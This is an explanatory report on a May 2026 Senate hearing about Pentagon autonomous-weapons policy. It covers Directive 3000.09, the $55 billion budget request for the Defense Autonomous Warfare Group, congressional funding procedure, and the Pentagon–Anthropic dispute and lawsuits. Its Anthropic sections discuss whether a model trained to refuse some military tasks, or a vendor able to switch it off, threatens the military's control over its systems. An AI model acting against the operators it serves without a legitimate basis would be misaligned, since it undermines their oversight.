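# The May 2026 Senate warning that Pentagon autonomous weapons policy lags a $55 billion drone budget

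## Background: drones, defense budgets and Pentagon directives

On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told a Senate hearing that Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons probably lagged behind the programs it governs. The Pentagon was asking Congress to raise the yearly budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and fields uncrewed and autonomous weapons across the services, from $225 million to about $55 billion. Ernst was referring to Directive 3000.09, the department's internal rules on autonomy in weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in his testimony that the directive needed updating. The official transcript is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). Some press coverage gets DAWG's name wrong; Military Times, for example, calls it the "Working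 Group".

### Who picks the target

News reports use "drone" for machines that need very different amounts of human control. The familiar kind on the front in Ukraine is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, often straight into the target. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the crew behind a typical strike. Each drone has its own pilot, someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. A strike by one drone on one target takes three to six people. The crew also needs an unbroken radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. Most such drones are useless without it, which is a large part of the military case for automating more of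 the work.

Software that proposes targets to a person can run in a command center instead of a drone. It searches sensor data and shows likely targets to an officer, who accepts or rejects them. The main American example of targeting software is the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting program that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made a program of record in March 2026. Maven is not a munition, but it affects which targets the people with munitions consider.

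Once someone launches an autonomous weapon, its sensors and software choose a target and attack it without a person making that decision. Bondar and Mande's example is Russia's V2U drone, though they are inconsistent about how autonomous it is. They write that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The safest reading is probably that the V2U can do some of this without a person some of the time.

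Senior defense officials have never publicly confirmed whether the United States has autonomous weapons or is developing them, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject. American policy does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to many news reports. The Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A sophisticated guided missile is therefore not fully autonomous if a person chose its target.

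Autonomous weapons do not have to involve large language models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude, or any other frontier AI model, in an autonomous weapon.

### Ukraine, Iran and the LUCAS drone

By the time of the hearing, drones were carrying out most strikes in Ukraine. Bondar and Mande put their share at roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and report that Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Casualty figures are less precise. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said in March that drones accounted for more than half of all battlefield casualties (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). A Reuters report published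 in The Straits Times at the end of September, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, gave an estimate of about 70 percent, but only for Russian casualties, so the two figures do not show a trend.

Away from the front, Russia sends long-range drones at Ukrainian cities. In October 2025 it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone, meaning that it destroys itself when it hits its target. It is cheap enough to fire in large numbers, and defenders often use far more expensive interceptors to stop it.

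The United States copied it to make LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, which costs around $35,000 apiece. Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) gives the FLM 136 model a range of about 500 miles and a maximum payload of 40 pounds. A Navy crew first launched a LUCAS from a ship, the USS *Santa Barbara*, in the Persian Gulf on 16 December 2025, according to *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025) from Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East.

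The drone was used in combat ten weeks later. American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Central Command announced in a statement carried by Task & Purpose that Task Force Scorpion Strike had used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. Crews fired them from the ground, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*. Reed said that within days American and Israeli forces had used hundreds of one-way attack drones, and Iran's own drone attacks had caused American casualties. Michael told the May hearing that trying LUCAS out in the theater had sped up its development and helped make it a program of record.

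Public accounts of LUCAS's combat debut in the Iran strikes do not describe the drone selecting its own targets, so they do not establish it as the first American weapon to do so in combat. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes the Shahed family, on which LUCAS is modeled, as simple aircraft that follow a pre-programmed flight path. A person sets the destination before launch. LUCAS may do more than the original, since DefenseScoop lists swarming among its capabilities. Swarming implies some coordination between drones in the air, but drones can coordinate without selecting targets.

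Both wars pushed Congress and the Pentagon toward buying drones in large numbers. At the March hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, said China held more than 90 percent of the world market for small non-military drones and the American industry was starting from near zero.

### How Congress pays for weapons

The process begins with the President's budget request, a proposal for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. It is due around the first Monday in February but is sometimes late. The $55 billion for DAWG was a line in the fiscal 2027 request, and Congress had not approved any of it at the time of the hearing.

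Two sets of committees then work on it. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes programs at stated amounts but provides no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls the act a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will later fund. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year with an NDAA. The act is also where lawmakers usually put restrictions on the Pentagon.

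The Constitution requires an appropriation made by law before money can be drawn from the Treasury. The defense subcommittees of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the bill that provides most of the Pentagon's funding, and both chambers must pass the same text. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations explains that passage in the Senate often requires 60 of 100 votes to end debate. A majority party with fewer than 60 seats then needs votes from the other party.

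Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which keeps funding at roughly the previous year's rate. The Pentagon began 21 of the last 27 fiscal years under a continuing resolution or a government shutdown, according to Seamus Daniels's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (CSIS, 2026). Under a continuing resolution, the department cannot start new programs or raise production rates unless Congress includes an exception. These restrictions are poorly suited to an organization whose budget is supposed to grow more than two-hundredfold in a year.

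Reconciliation is the way around the 60 votes. Congress created it in 1974 as a means of bringing tax and spending laws into line with its own budget plan, and it works in two stages:

1. The House and Senate adopt the same budget resolution, with instructions that name particular committees and give each a dollar target. A committee without an instruction can contribute nothing to the bill.
2. The named committees draft the legislation, the Budget Committees assemble it without substantive changes, and both chambers vote. Senate debate stops after 20 hours, so a simple majority is enough.

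Reconciliation is fast, but the Senate's Byrd rule limits what a bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is incidental to its policy. If the objection stands, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) sets out six such tests. A party with a bare majority can put billions of dollars for drones into a reconciliation bill, but a clause requiring a human decision before those drones fire would be an obvious candidate for removal.

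According to Gettinger (2026) of the Congressional Research Service, Congress first used this procedure to give the Pentagon extra money in the fiscal 2026 cycle, through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. The act provided about $157 billion for defense. Lawmakers on both the authorizing and the appropriating committees objected when the Navy planned to buy destroyers and a submarine with this money instead of funding them through the regular bills. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $350 billion through the same procedure, as part of a $1.5 trillion defense request.

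Ernst chaired the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, one of seven under the Senate Armed Services Committee. A subcommittee can call officials to testify and put their answers on the record. It also drafts its portion of the NDAA, with policy language and recommended funding levels, and votes, usually in closed session, to send that draft to the full committee. Anything it writes about autonomous weapons must then get through the full committee, the Senate floor and negotiation with the House before it reaches the President. The subcommittee cannot appropriate money or rewrite a Pentagon directive. Ernst's timing left room for action, since the full committee did not approve its version of the 2027 NDAA until June.

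### What a Pentagon directive is

The Pentagon calls its written internal rules issuances. Directives are issuances in which the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense sets policy. The current manual for producing issuances is the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, and both names appear in official papers.

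Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original on 25 January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, including the Secretary's office, the military departments and the combatant commands that run operations, so program managers and commanders must follow it. It does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which is outside the department, and it exempts some of the department's own systems, such as cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones.

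The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, as it did in 2023. Under the directive, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary may waive this review and its associated checks, but the rest of the directive still applies.

A statute is harder to change than a directive. Only Congress can amend or repeal one, with the President's signature or over a veto, and officials have no general power to waive it. Statutes and treaties also rank above the directive. If the Pentagon withdrew Directive 3000.09, the law of war would still apply to every weapon the directive now covers, but the department's approval steps would no longer be required.

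So far, Congress has legislated on the directive by imposing reporting requirements. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act extended the notification requirement to waivers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI legislation, the notice is due within 30 days of the waiver and must describe the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration, with a classified annex if needed. Under all three provisions, the department can act before telling the committees and does not need their consent.

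## What was said at the 19 May 2026 hearing

The hearing concerned the Pentagon's science and technology budget, and DAWG took up only a few minutes of it. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities met from 3:00 to 4:29 p.m. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, testified. Research officials Chris Manning of the Army, Dave Tremper of the Navy and Janet Wolfson of the Air Force sat beside him. Nobody came from the Pentagon's policy office, which takes the lead on amending Directive 3000.09.

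The transcript lists seven senators as present. Ernst, who chaired the hearing, was the only Republican. The Democrats were Elissa Slotkin and Gary Peters of Michigan, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Tim Kaine of Virginia and Mark Kelly of Arizona. The transcript records no remarks by Kaine.

Only Ernst and Slotkin pressed the question of how to govern autonomous weapons and military AI. Shaheen asked about unexplained illnesses among government personnel, small-business research grants and chemical pollution at military bases. Reed asked whose budget was going up and whose was going down. Peters asked about lasers as a defense against drone swarms, then joined Slotkin and Kelly in an argument over the AI company Anthropic. That argument ran much longer than any discussion of DAWG.

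DAWG came up three times. Michael first mentioned it in reply to Reed, as one of two big requests outside his office's core research budget; the other was for computing power. He described an "autonomous warfare group" that would coordinate work on drones and defenses against them. Ernst raised DAWG in her question about the directive and again near the end, when she said it relied heavily on commercial companies new to defense work.

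### Ernst's question and Michael's answer

Ernst began her question by saying that the department had made major strides in autonomous warfare and that the committee largely backed its direction. But she said the "policy architecture" had to scale up with the programs, and that "we probably lag behind" on that.

Her reasons were that the Pentagon wanted such a large increase for DAWG and that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

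The budget figures show that the Pentagon wants to buy far more of these weapons, but not that its rules are wrong for them. A good rule can cover ten weapons or ten thousand if there are enough people to apply it. Her point about targeting bears more directly on the substance of the directive, but she did not name a provision that fails, a weapon the directive does not cover or an incident it should have prevented. As she presented it, the worry was plausible but still needed testing against the directive's text.

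She asked if the department had formally reviewed whether its governance framework was keeping pace with DAWG's growth, and what should be done if the framework was falling behind.

Michael answered the second part of Ernst's question. He said that the rules had to evolve, that the directive "absolutely needs updating", and that the policy side of the department would take the lead. He did not say whether a formal review had taken place, and Ernst did not ask again. The hearing record therefore does not show whether the department had begun a review before the President ordered the directive updated on 5 June.

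Press accounts make this gap hard to see. Military Times reported Ernst's criticism and Michael's agreement but left out her question about a review. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, printed the question but began Michael's reply at "absolutely needs updating", cutting the part where he pointed to the policy office. It also misquoted his prediction about how often the rules would change. According to the official transcript, he expected them to change more often than in the past, "and it ought to", but The Cipher Brief had him expecting them to change more often "than it ought to".

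Michael gave three reasons for an update: more capable technology, more capable adversaries, and lessons from the war with Iran. He said the war had shown a need for autonomous systems to find mines and others to destroy them. His second example was Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system. It would include a space-based interceptor meant to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile separates into decoys and multiple munitions.

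Autonomy would therefore carry "different risk levels" in different uses, he said, and policy had to account for them. He did not say what the levels were, who would assign them or which level would apply to an attack drone that selects human targets. He added that any new policy had to be consistent with American values, the threat and the state of the technology.

The idea is sensible for the cases Michael picked, but those were easy ones. A mine-clearing machine attacks an object, and an interceptor with 90 seconds to work leaves little time for a person to approve each shot. Michael did not discuss the case Ernst had asked about, which was software that finds targets for large numbers of autonomous munitions, where a mistake can kill the wrong people.

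Ernst and Michael also may not have wanted the same update. Ernst was talking about oversight catching up with the weapons. Michael's reasons were mostly about the capabilities the military wanted and the threats it might face, which could support looser rules as easily as tighter ones. His reference to American values vaguely suggests tighter rules, but the exchange doesn't show which checks he would have added or removed.

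Ernst said she "absolutely" agreed with him. She did not want anyone to take oversight as opposition to the department's goals, and she accepted that China and Russia had fewer governance constraints on autonomous systems. She said the United States still had to align its weapons with its values, then yielded her remaining time.

### Slotkin: Congress should set the limits

Ernst credited Slotkin with raising the policy problem first. Earlier in the hearing, Slotkin had asked Michael how the country could keep its values and still win an AI race against a rival without guardrails. She mentioned the principles behind her own bill: a human should take part in life-and-death decisions and decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the military should not use AI for domestic surveillance.

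Michael replied by talking about how to win. He said the United States had a lead of 6 to 12 months and could extend it through chips, electricity, innovation and investment. He said it also had to stop Chinese developers from "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. He did not say which guardrails the American military should accept.

Slotkin returned to the subject right after Ernst's exchange and compared AI to nuclear weapons. The government had funded and run the program that built the first atomic bomb, whereas private companies are doing the most powerful work in AI. Slotkin thought this gave Congress more responsibility for the rules, and she did not believe a company should decide them. She said Congress should provide "left and right limits", as it had when nuclear technology was new, instead of telling industry to "go bonkers".

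She also answered the argument that Chinese misconduct makes American restraint foolish by saying that the United States had entered arms control talks without trusting the Soviet Union to do the right thing. She said she was glad to hear that President Trump and Xi Jinping had apparently discussed some sort of AI guardrails at their summit.

The wartime Manhattan Project is a poor model of congressional oversight because, as Military Times pointed out, the Roosevelt administration often hid from Congress where the project's money was going. Her comparison works better for the years after the war. Her argument does not really depend on the comparison, though, because Congress can limit what technology the Pentagon buys and how the Pentagon uses it, no matter who invented it.

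Ernst wanted the department to update its own directive, but Slotkin wanted a stronger measure, with Congress writing the limits into law.

Earlier answers to Reed's budget questions had shown how much the services were counting on private companies. Manning said the Army's science and technology request had risen about 11 percent, to $2.773 billion, but autonomy was one of two areas where the Army "took risk" and planned to rely on commercial investment instead. Wolfson said the Air Force had accepted "near-term risk" in autonomous AI for collaborative platforms (drones that fly with crewed aircraft). Its overall request had also risen, from $2.534 billion to $2.78 billion.

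In budget hearings, "taking risk" usually means giving something less money than it might need and accepting the consequences. Neither official put a figure on the risk, and no senator asked for one. Taking that risk while requesting $55 billion for autonomous warfare looks odd but isn't necessarily contradictory, since the services may be right that industry will do the research anyway. But it does leave them more dependent on what companies are willing to build, and on what terms.

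### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

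Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to change its mind. That day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Formal papers followed in early March, and the department had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

Anthropic based its refusal on autonomous weapons mainly on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He said publicly, according to the German broadcaster DW, that AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also accepted that military decisions belong to the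 department and said his company had never objected to a particular operation. But Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

Slotkin said she could not understand why the Pentagon had picked a fight with one of the leading American AI companies if winning the race mattered so much. Peters similarly said the military needed access to every frontier model and should not label a world leader in the field a security risk.

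Michael answered that seven of eight companies had accepted the department's terms and one had refused. He said the existing contract for Claude prohibited battlefield management applications, weapons development, directing Golden Dome-style interceptions, and targeting military infrastructure, even an adversary's in wartime. He added that Anthropic could "shut the system off" if the military used it in a way the company disliked.

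Peters had not seen these limits in public before and asked for the contract. Michael promised to show it to him if the department's lawyers and nondisclosure agreements allowed it, and said Anthropic could give permission at any time.

Some of the wording was already public. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, had quoted Anthropic's general usage policy, which prohibits using Claude to produce, modify or design weapons. The policy also mentions "battlefield management applications", but as an example within a ban on tracking people without their consent, which is narrower than a ban on all battlefield management. The contract Michael was reading from may have used broader wording.

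Even if Michael's list was accurate, it described the old terms. By the court's account, Anthropic had offered to give up most of its restrictions, and the talks failed over the remaining two, neither of which was on his list. Slotkin, Peters and Kelly argued with him about Anthropic but didn't mention that one of the two concerned autonomous weapons, and nobody else connected the dispute to the hearing's discussion of those weapons.

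While explaining why the department wanted several suppliers, Michael said Google had a great deal of video from YouTube and its Nest home cameras and might therefore offer better capability for autonomous weapons. His remark was about what Google could contribute, and it does not show that the Pentagon had put a Google model in a weapon.

Kelly read out the statute Hegseth had invoked, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. He reminded Michael that he had worried on a podcast in March that a software failure or refusal could leave troops at risk in the middle of a fight. But American forces had used Claude against Iran since 28 February, and the department's own chief information officer had testified in late March that they were still using it. Kelly asked why the department would leave Claude with troops for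 one second longer if it was that dangerous, and why it would call Claude's maker a sabotage risk if the software was safe enough for them to use.

Michael said the department had stopped all updates and the cloud provider had frozen access, so nobody could change the code during a battle. Kelly replied that the code must then have been safe on the day they froze it. Michael disagreed, saying the company's restrictions "could still be built into the code" and the military was avoiding the uses where they might matter.

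Facts later established in court contradict Michael's claim that the company could switch the system off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. To change Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before it replaces the old one. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

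His fallback argument is better. A model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening, and freezing the code would preserve that tendency. Whether that makes the supplier a security risk is a separate question, on which courts have since disagreed.

Michael also said that Anthropic had questioned the use of its software in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that this made it seem an unreliable partner. Kelly asked whether asking questions made a company unreliable. Michael replied that the questioning and the written terms together did. The court record of what appears to be the same episode includes a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to one of the department's software vendors, but not what the concern was. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

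Kelly then asked how many of the other companies had signed after Claude "got fired", and Michael said all of them had. Kelly asked whether they had seen what happened and concluded that they had to agree. "Absolutely no," Michael replied, but he then allowed that OpenAI might be an exception. He took the companies' agreement as proof that the terms were reasonable. It is weak proof, because Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so a company that wanted the Pentagon's business had little room to refuse.

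Slotkin asked the three service officials whether they were using Anthropic in classified systems and what removing it would cost. Manning knew of some use in the Army. Tremper could not confirm any in the Navy, and Wolfson said the Air Force was still identifying where it had the software. None had a cost estimate. Slotkin asked them to provide the figures before the committee wrote the NDAA.

Ernst did not join the Democrats' criticism of the designation, but in closing she said the department should have had the foresight to question Anthropic's terms while it was negotiating the contracts.

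The administration was not entirely consistent about those terms either. Soon after the hearing, The Cipher Brief cited news reports that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had overruled the designation for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency. The revised contract reportedly dropped the "any lawful use" language and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data. If the reports are right, the agency, which is part of the Defense Department, accepted a limit much like one Hegseth had rejected.

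### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It heard oral argument on 19 May, the same day as the Senate hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In early June, Hegseth turned down the company's request to reconsider, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

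On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the statute that Kelly quoted. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "we are very close here". She thought this was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

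On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that "any person", not only an "adversary", may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

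This is close to the argument Michael had fallen back on with Kelly, and it is very broad. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying.

The two rulings can be reconciled on the meaning of the statutes, since the statutes are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because Lin found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had acted because of a contract disagreement.

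Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

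For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael again objected to limits on battlefield management and weapons development. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not use it for "war activities".

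## What the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group does and who controls it

DAWG had existed only since 2025 when Ernst brought it up at the hearing. Defense Secretary Hegseth later gave the power to approve, fund and stop most drone programs to an office created after the hearing, and by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had folded DAWG into a new task force. Ernst's question about whether the rules were keeping up with DAWG therefore soon applied to other offices as well.

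### Replicator and the move to Special Operations Command

The Pentagon announced DAWG's predecessor, Replicator, in 2023, aiming to field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable drones by August 2025 to counter China. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that deals with commercial technology companies, ran the program. The number of drones delivered is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that it seemed to be in the hundreds.

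Current and former officials told the newspaper that turf wars inside the Pentagon had slowed the work. Some established contractors also thought DIU favored Silicon Valley newcomers. Replicator also lacked a permanent home and steady funding, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), and members of Congress criticized its slow progress.

In November 2025 the Pentagon said the whole Replicator portfolio had moved to DAWG, within U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM), the headquarters for units such as the Navy SEALs. Hegseth put SOCOM's vice commander, Marine Lt. Gen. Francis Donovan, in charge. In the same statement, the Pentagon described Replicator as an example of how it used to "go around the existing system" and promised reforms that would make this unnecessary. DAWG also seems to go around that system, since it has hand-picked staff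 and special purchasing powers.

SOCOM had some claim to the job. In an April 2026 statement to the Senate, excerpted by Small Wars Journal, its leaders said special operations forces often try out new technology before the rest of the military. But two former defense officials warned The Washington Times that the new structure could run into problems Replicator had already worked through. One hoped DAWG would remember that the big traditional contractors often can't raise production quickly, while firms backed by venture capital can.

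SOCOM also had less control over DAWG than the phrase "within SOCOM" implies. In their April statement, SOCOM's commander, Adm. Frank Bradley, and Derrick Anderson, the assistant secretary who oversees special operations, called DAWG "a Department of War-led activity" for which SOCOM was the only joint force provider. SOCOM apparently supplied the people while the department's leaders set the direction. Deputy Secretary Feinberg and Emil Michael had been working with Donovan on Replicator's goals since the transfer.

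### How operators, engineers and buyers work together

By March 2026, Army Maj. Gen. Steven Marks had replaced Donovan as director. In his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, Marks (2026) said DAWG's mission was to synchronize "operational demand with technical innovation and industrial capacity". In practice, this means putting the people who will use a weapon on the same team as the engineers who build it and the officials who buy it.

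The work starts with a problem from a regional command, such as Central Command in the Middle East. DAWG picks operators with experience of similar missions. They push a system hard enough to find its limits while engineers beside them make changes. Buyers can then give manufacturers what Marks called a clear "demand signal", telling them what to build with less risk that the military will change its mind.

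Marks told the senators that, in addition to equipment, DAWG's teams would develop the doctrine for using these weapons, which the services would then teach to the wider force, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. That gives a small group considerable influence over human control of the weapons, since doctrine can determine practical matters such as how many drones one person supervises.

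Marks's example of a rival to match was Rubicon, a well-funded Russian drone unit. Citing open sources, he said it buys its own equipment centrally, invents its own tactics, trains its own operators and works outside conventional Russian doctrine. It hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the Ukrainian front. He thought Russia's advantage came as much from how the unit is organized as from the drones.

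Marks said DAWG's version of the model was working, but he gave the senators little evidence to check that claim. In his written statement, he claimed faster development but gave no delivery figure and named no weapon the group had produced. He also did not mention Directive 3000.09 or explain how DAWG decides what a weapon may do without a person. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii brought up the distances in the Pacific, Marks said the military needed one-way attack drones with much longer range than its current designs. He offered to discuss DAWG's effort in a classified setting.

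The wrong name "Working Group" may have come from a separate group that Marks also directed, a working group on the small-drone industry that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. At the same hearing, Reed asked whether that group was the DAWG, and Marks said it was, adding that the arrangement was "sometimes confusing". Another Pentagon witness called the DAWG the "Defense Autonomous Working Group" in his opening remarks.

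### Larger weapons than Drone Dominance buys

Drone Dominance is a separate Pentagon program that buys small first-person-view drones, mostly weighing less than 20 pounds. Wicker, the committee's chairman, said DAWG would lead on larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats. He mentioned LUCAS as a recent example of a one-way attack drone but did not say that DAWG had developed it. DAWG also works on "orchestrator" technology, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. This is software for directing many machines as a group.

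Marks said DAWG handled offensive drones and left defenses against drones to another body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. In May, however, Michael described DAWG as covering both.

Drone Dominance buys drones through competitions. Its manager, Travis Metz, planned to spend $1.1 billion over 18 months in four rounds. In the first, 25 companies came to Fort Benning, Georgia, for two weeks, and about 100 service members flew and scored their drones after two hours of training on each model. One task was to fly 10 kilometers and hit a target in a forest where radio links are poor. The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 drones from the winners at $5,000 each. Metz hoped to get the price below $2,000 by the last round, while Ukraine pays as little as $500.

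Some companies' small drones at Fort Benning used automatic target recognition for the last 100 meters. Metz wanted the second round, due in August, to favor drones that do not need constant piloting. Owen West, then the program's senior adviser, hoped to add more autonomy by the second or third round. Metz also said that companies might retrain the drones' AI models every night or every week, so the targeting software could change many times between the six-monthly competitions.

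Reed worried that large numbers of autonomous systems would increase the chance of miscalculation. Metz replied that operators were always "on the loop," meaning they watch the system and can step in, and that government lawyers were involved at every stage. Because Reed asked Metz, the answer covers Drone Dominance but not necessarily DAWG's larger weapons. An operator on the loop also might not approve each strike beforehand.

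By the fall the two programs were no longer clearly separate. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech* that Task Force Easy, a unit for small attack drones and ground robots, started out under DAWG. Its commander, Col. Michael Penn, said it was initially focusing on first-person-view attack drones. The task force also has a leading role in Swarm Forge, a project of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to get machines near the front to work together.

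### One manager for most Pentagon drones

On 29 June Hegseth signed a memo creating the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS). The Pentagon released the memo on 1 July, hours after Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) reported on it. A direct reporting manager skips the usual layers of the acquisition bureaucracy and answers to the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth had already appointed such managers for Golden Dome, submarines and the Air Force's largest programs.

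The Department of War's memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers small and medium-sized drones, ground robots, most unmanned boats, defenses against drones, and the AI and swarming software that runs them. It leaves out major acquisition programs. Military Times explained that the services therefore keep large aircraft such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

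Within that portfolio, the manager decides whether a program moves to its next stage and whether a weapon is ready for mass production. The manager can also stop the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. The office can change what the services request for drones, and it can redirect funds during the year under the department's rules for moving money between accounts. The Deputy Secretary settles disputes over these changes. The office has no authority over how commanders use their forces in combat.

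This partly met Ernst's request for a stronger "policy architecture", since one office could now set common standards and halt a bad weapon. But Hegseth also told the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount", and he made the office responsible for delivering the drones also set their safety standards and oversee their operational tests. An office under pressure to deliver quickly has little incentive to stop its own programs. Hegseth exempted the office's staff from hiring freezes and job cuts, a year after he had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30.

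Under the memo, the under secretary for policy remains in charge of departmental policy but must coordinate anything about unmanned systems with the new manager. Hegseth also set up an executive board to guide the manager. Its members are Feinberg, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the under secretaries for acquisition and for research, and the service secretaries. The under secretary for policy is not on the board, though Feinberg can add members. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or grant any exemption from it, so a weapon that needed senior review before June presumably still needs it, as well as the manager's approval.

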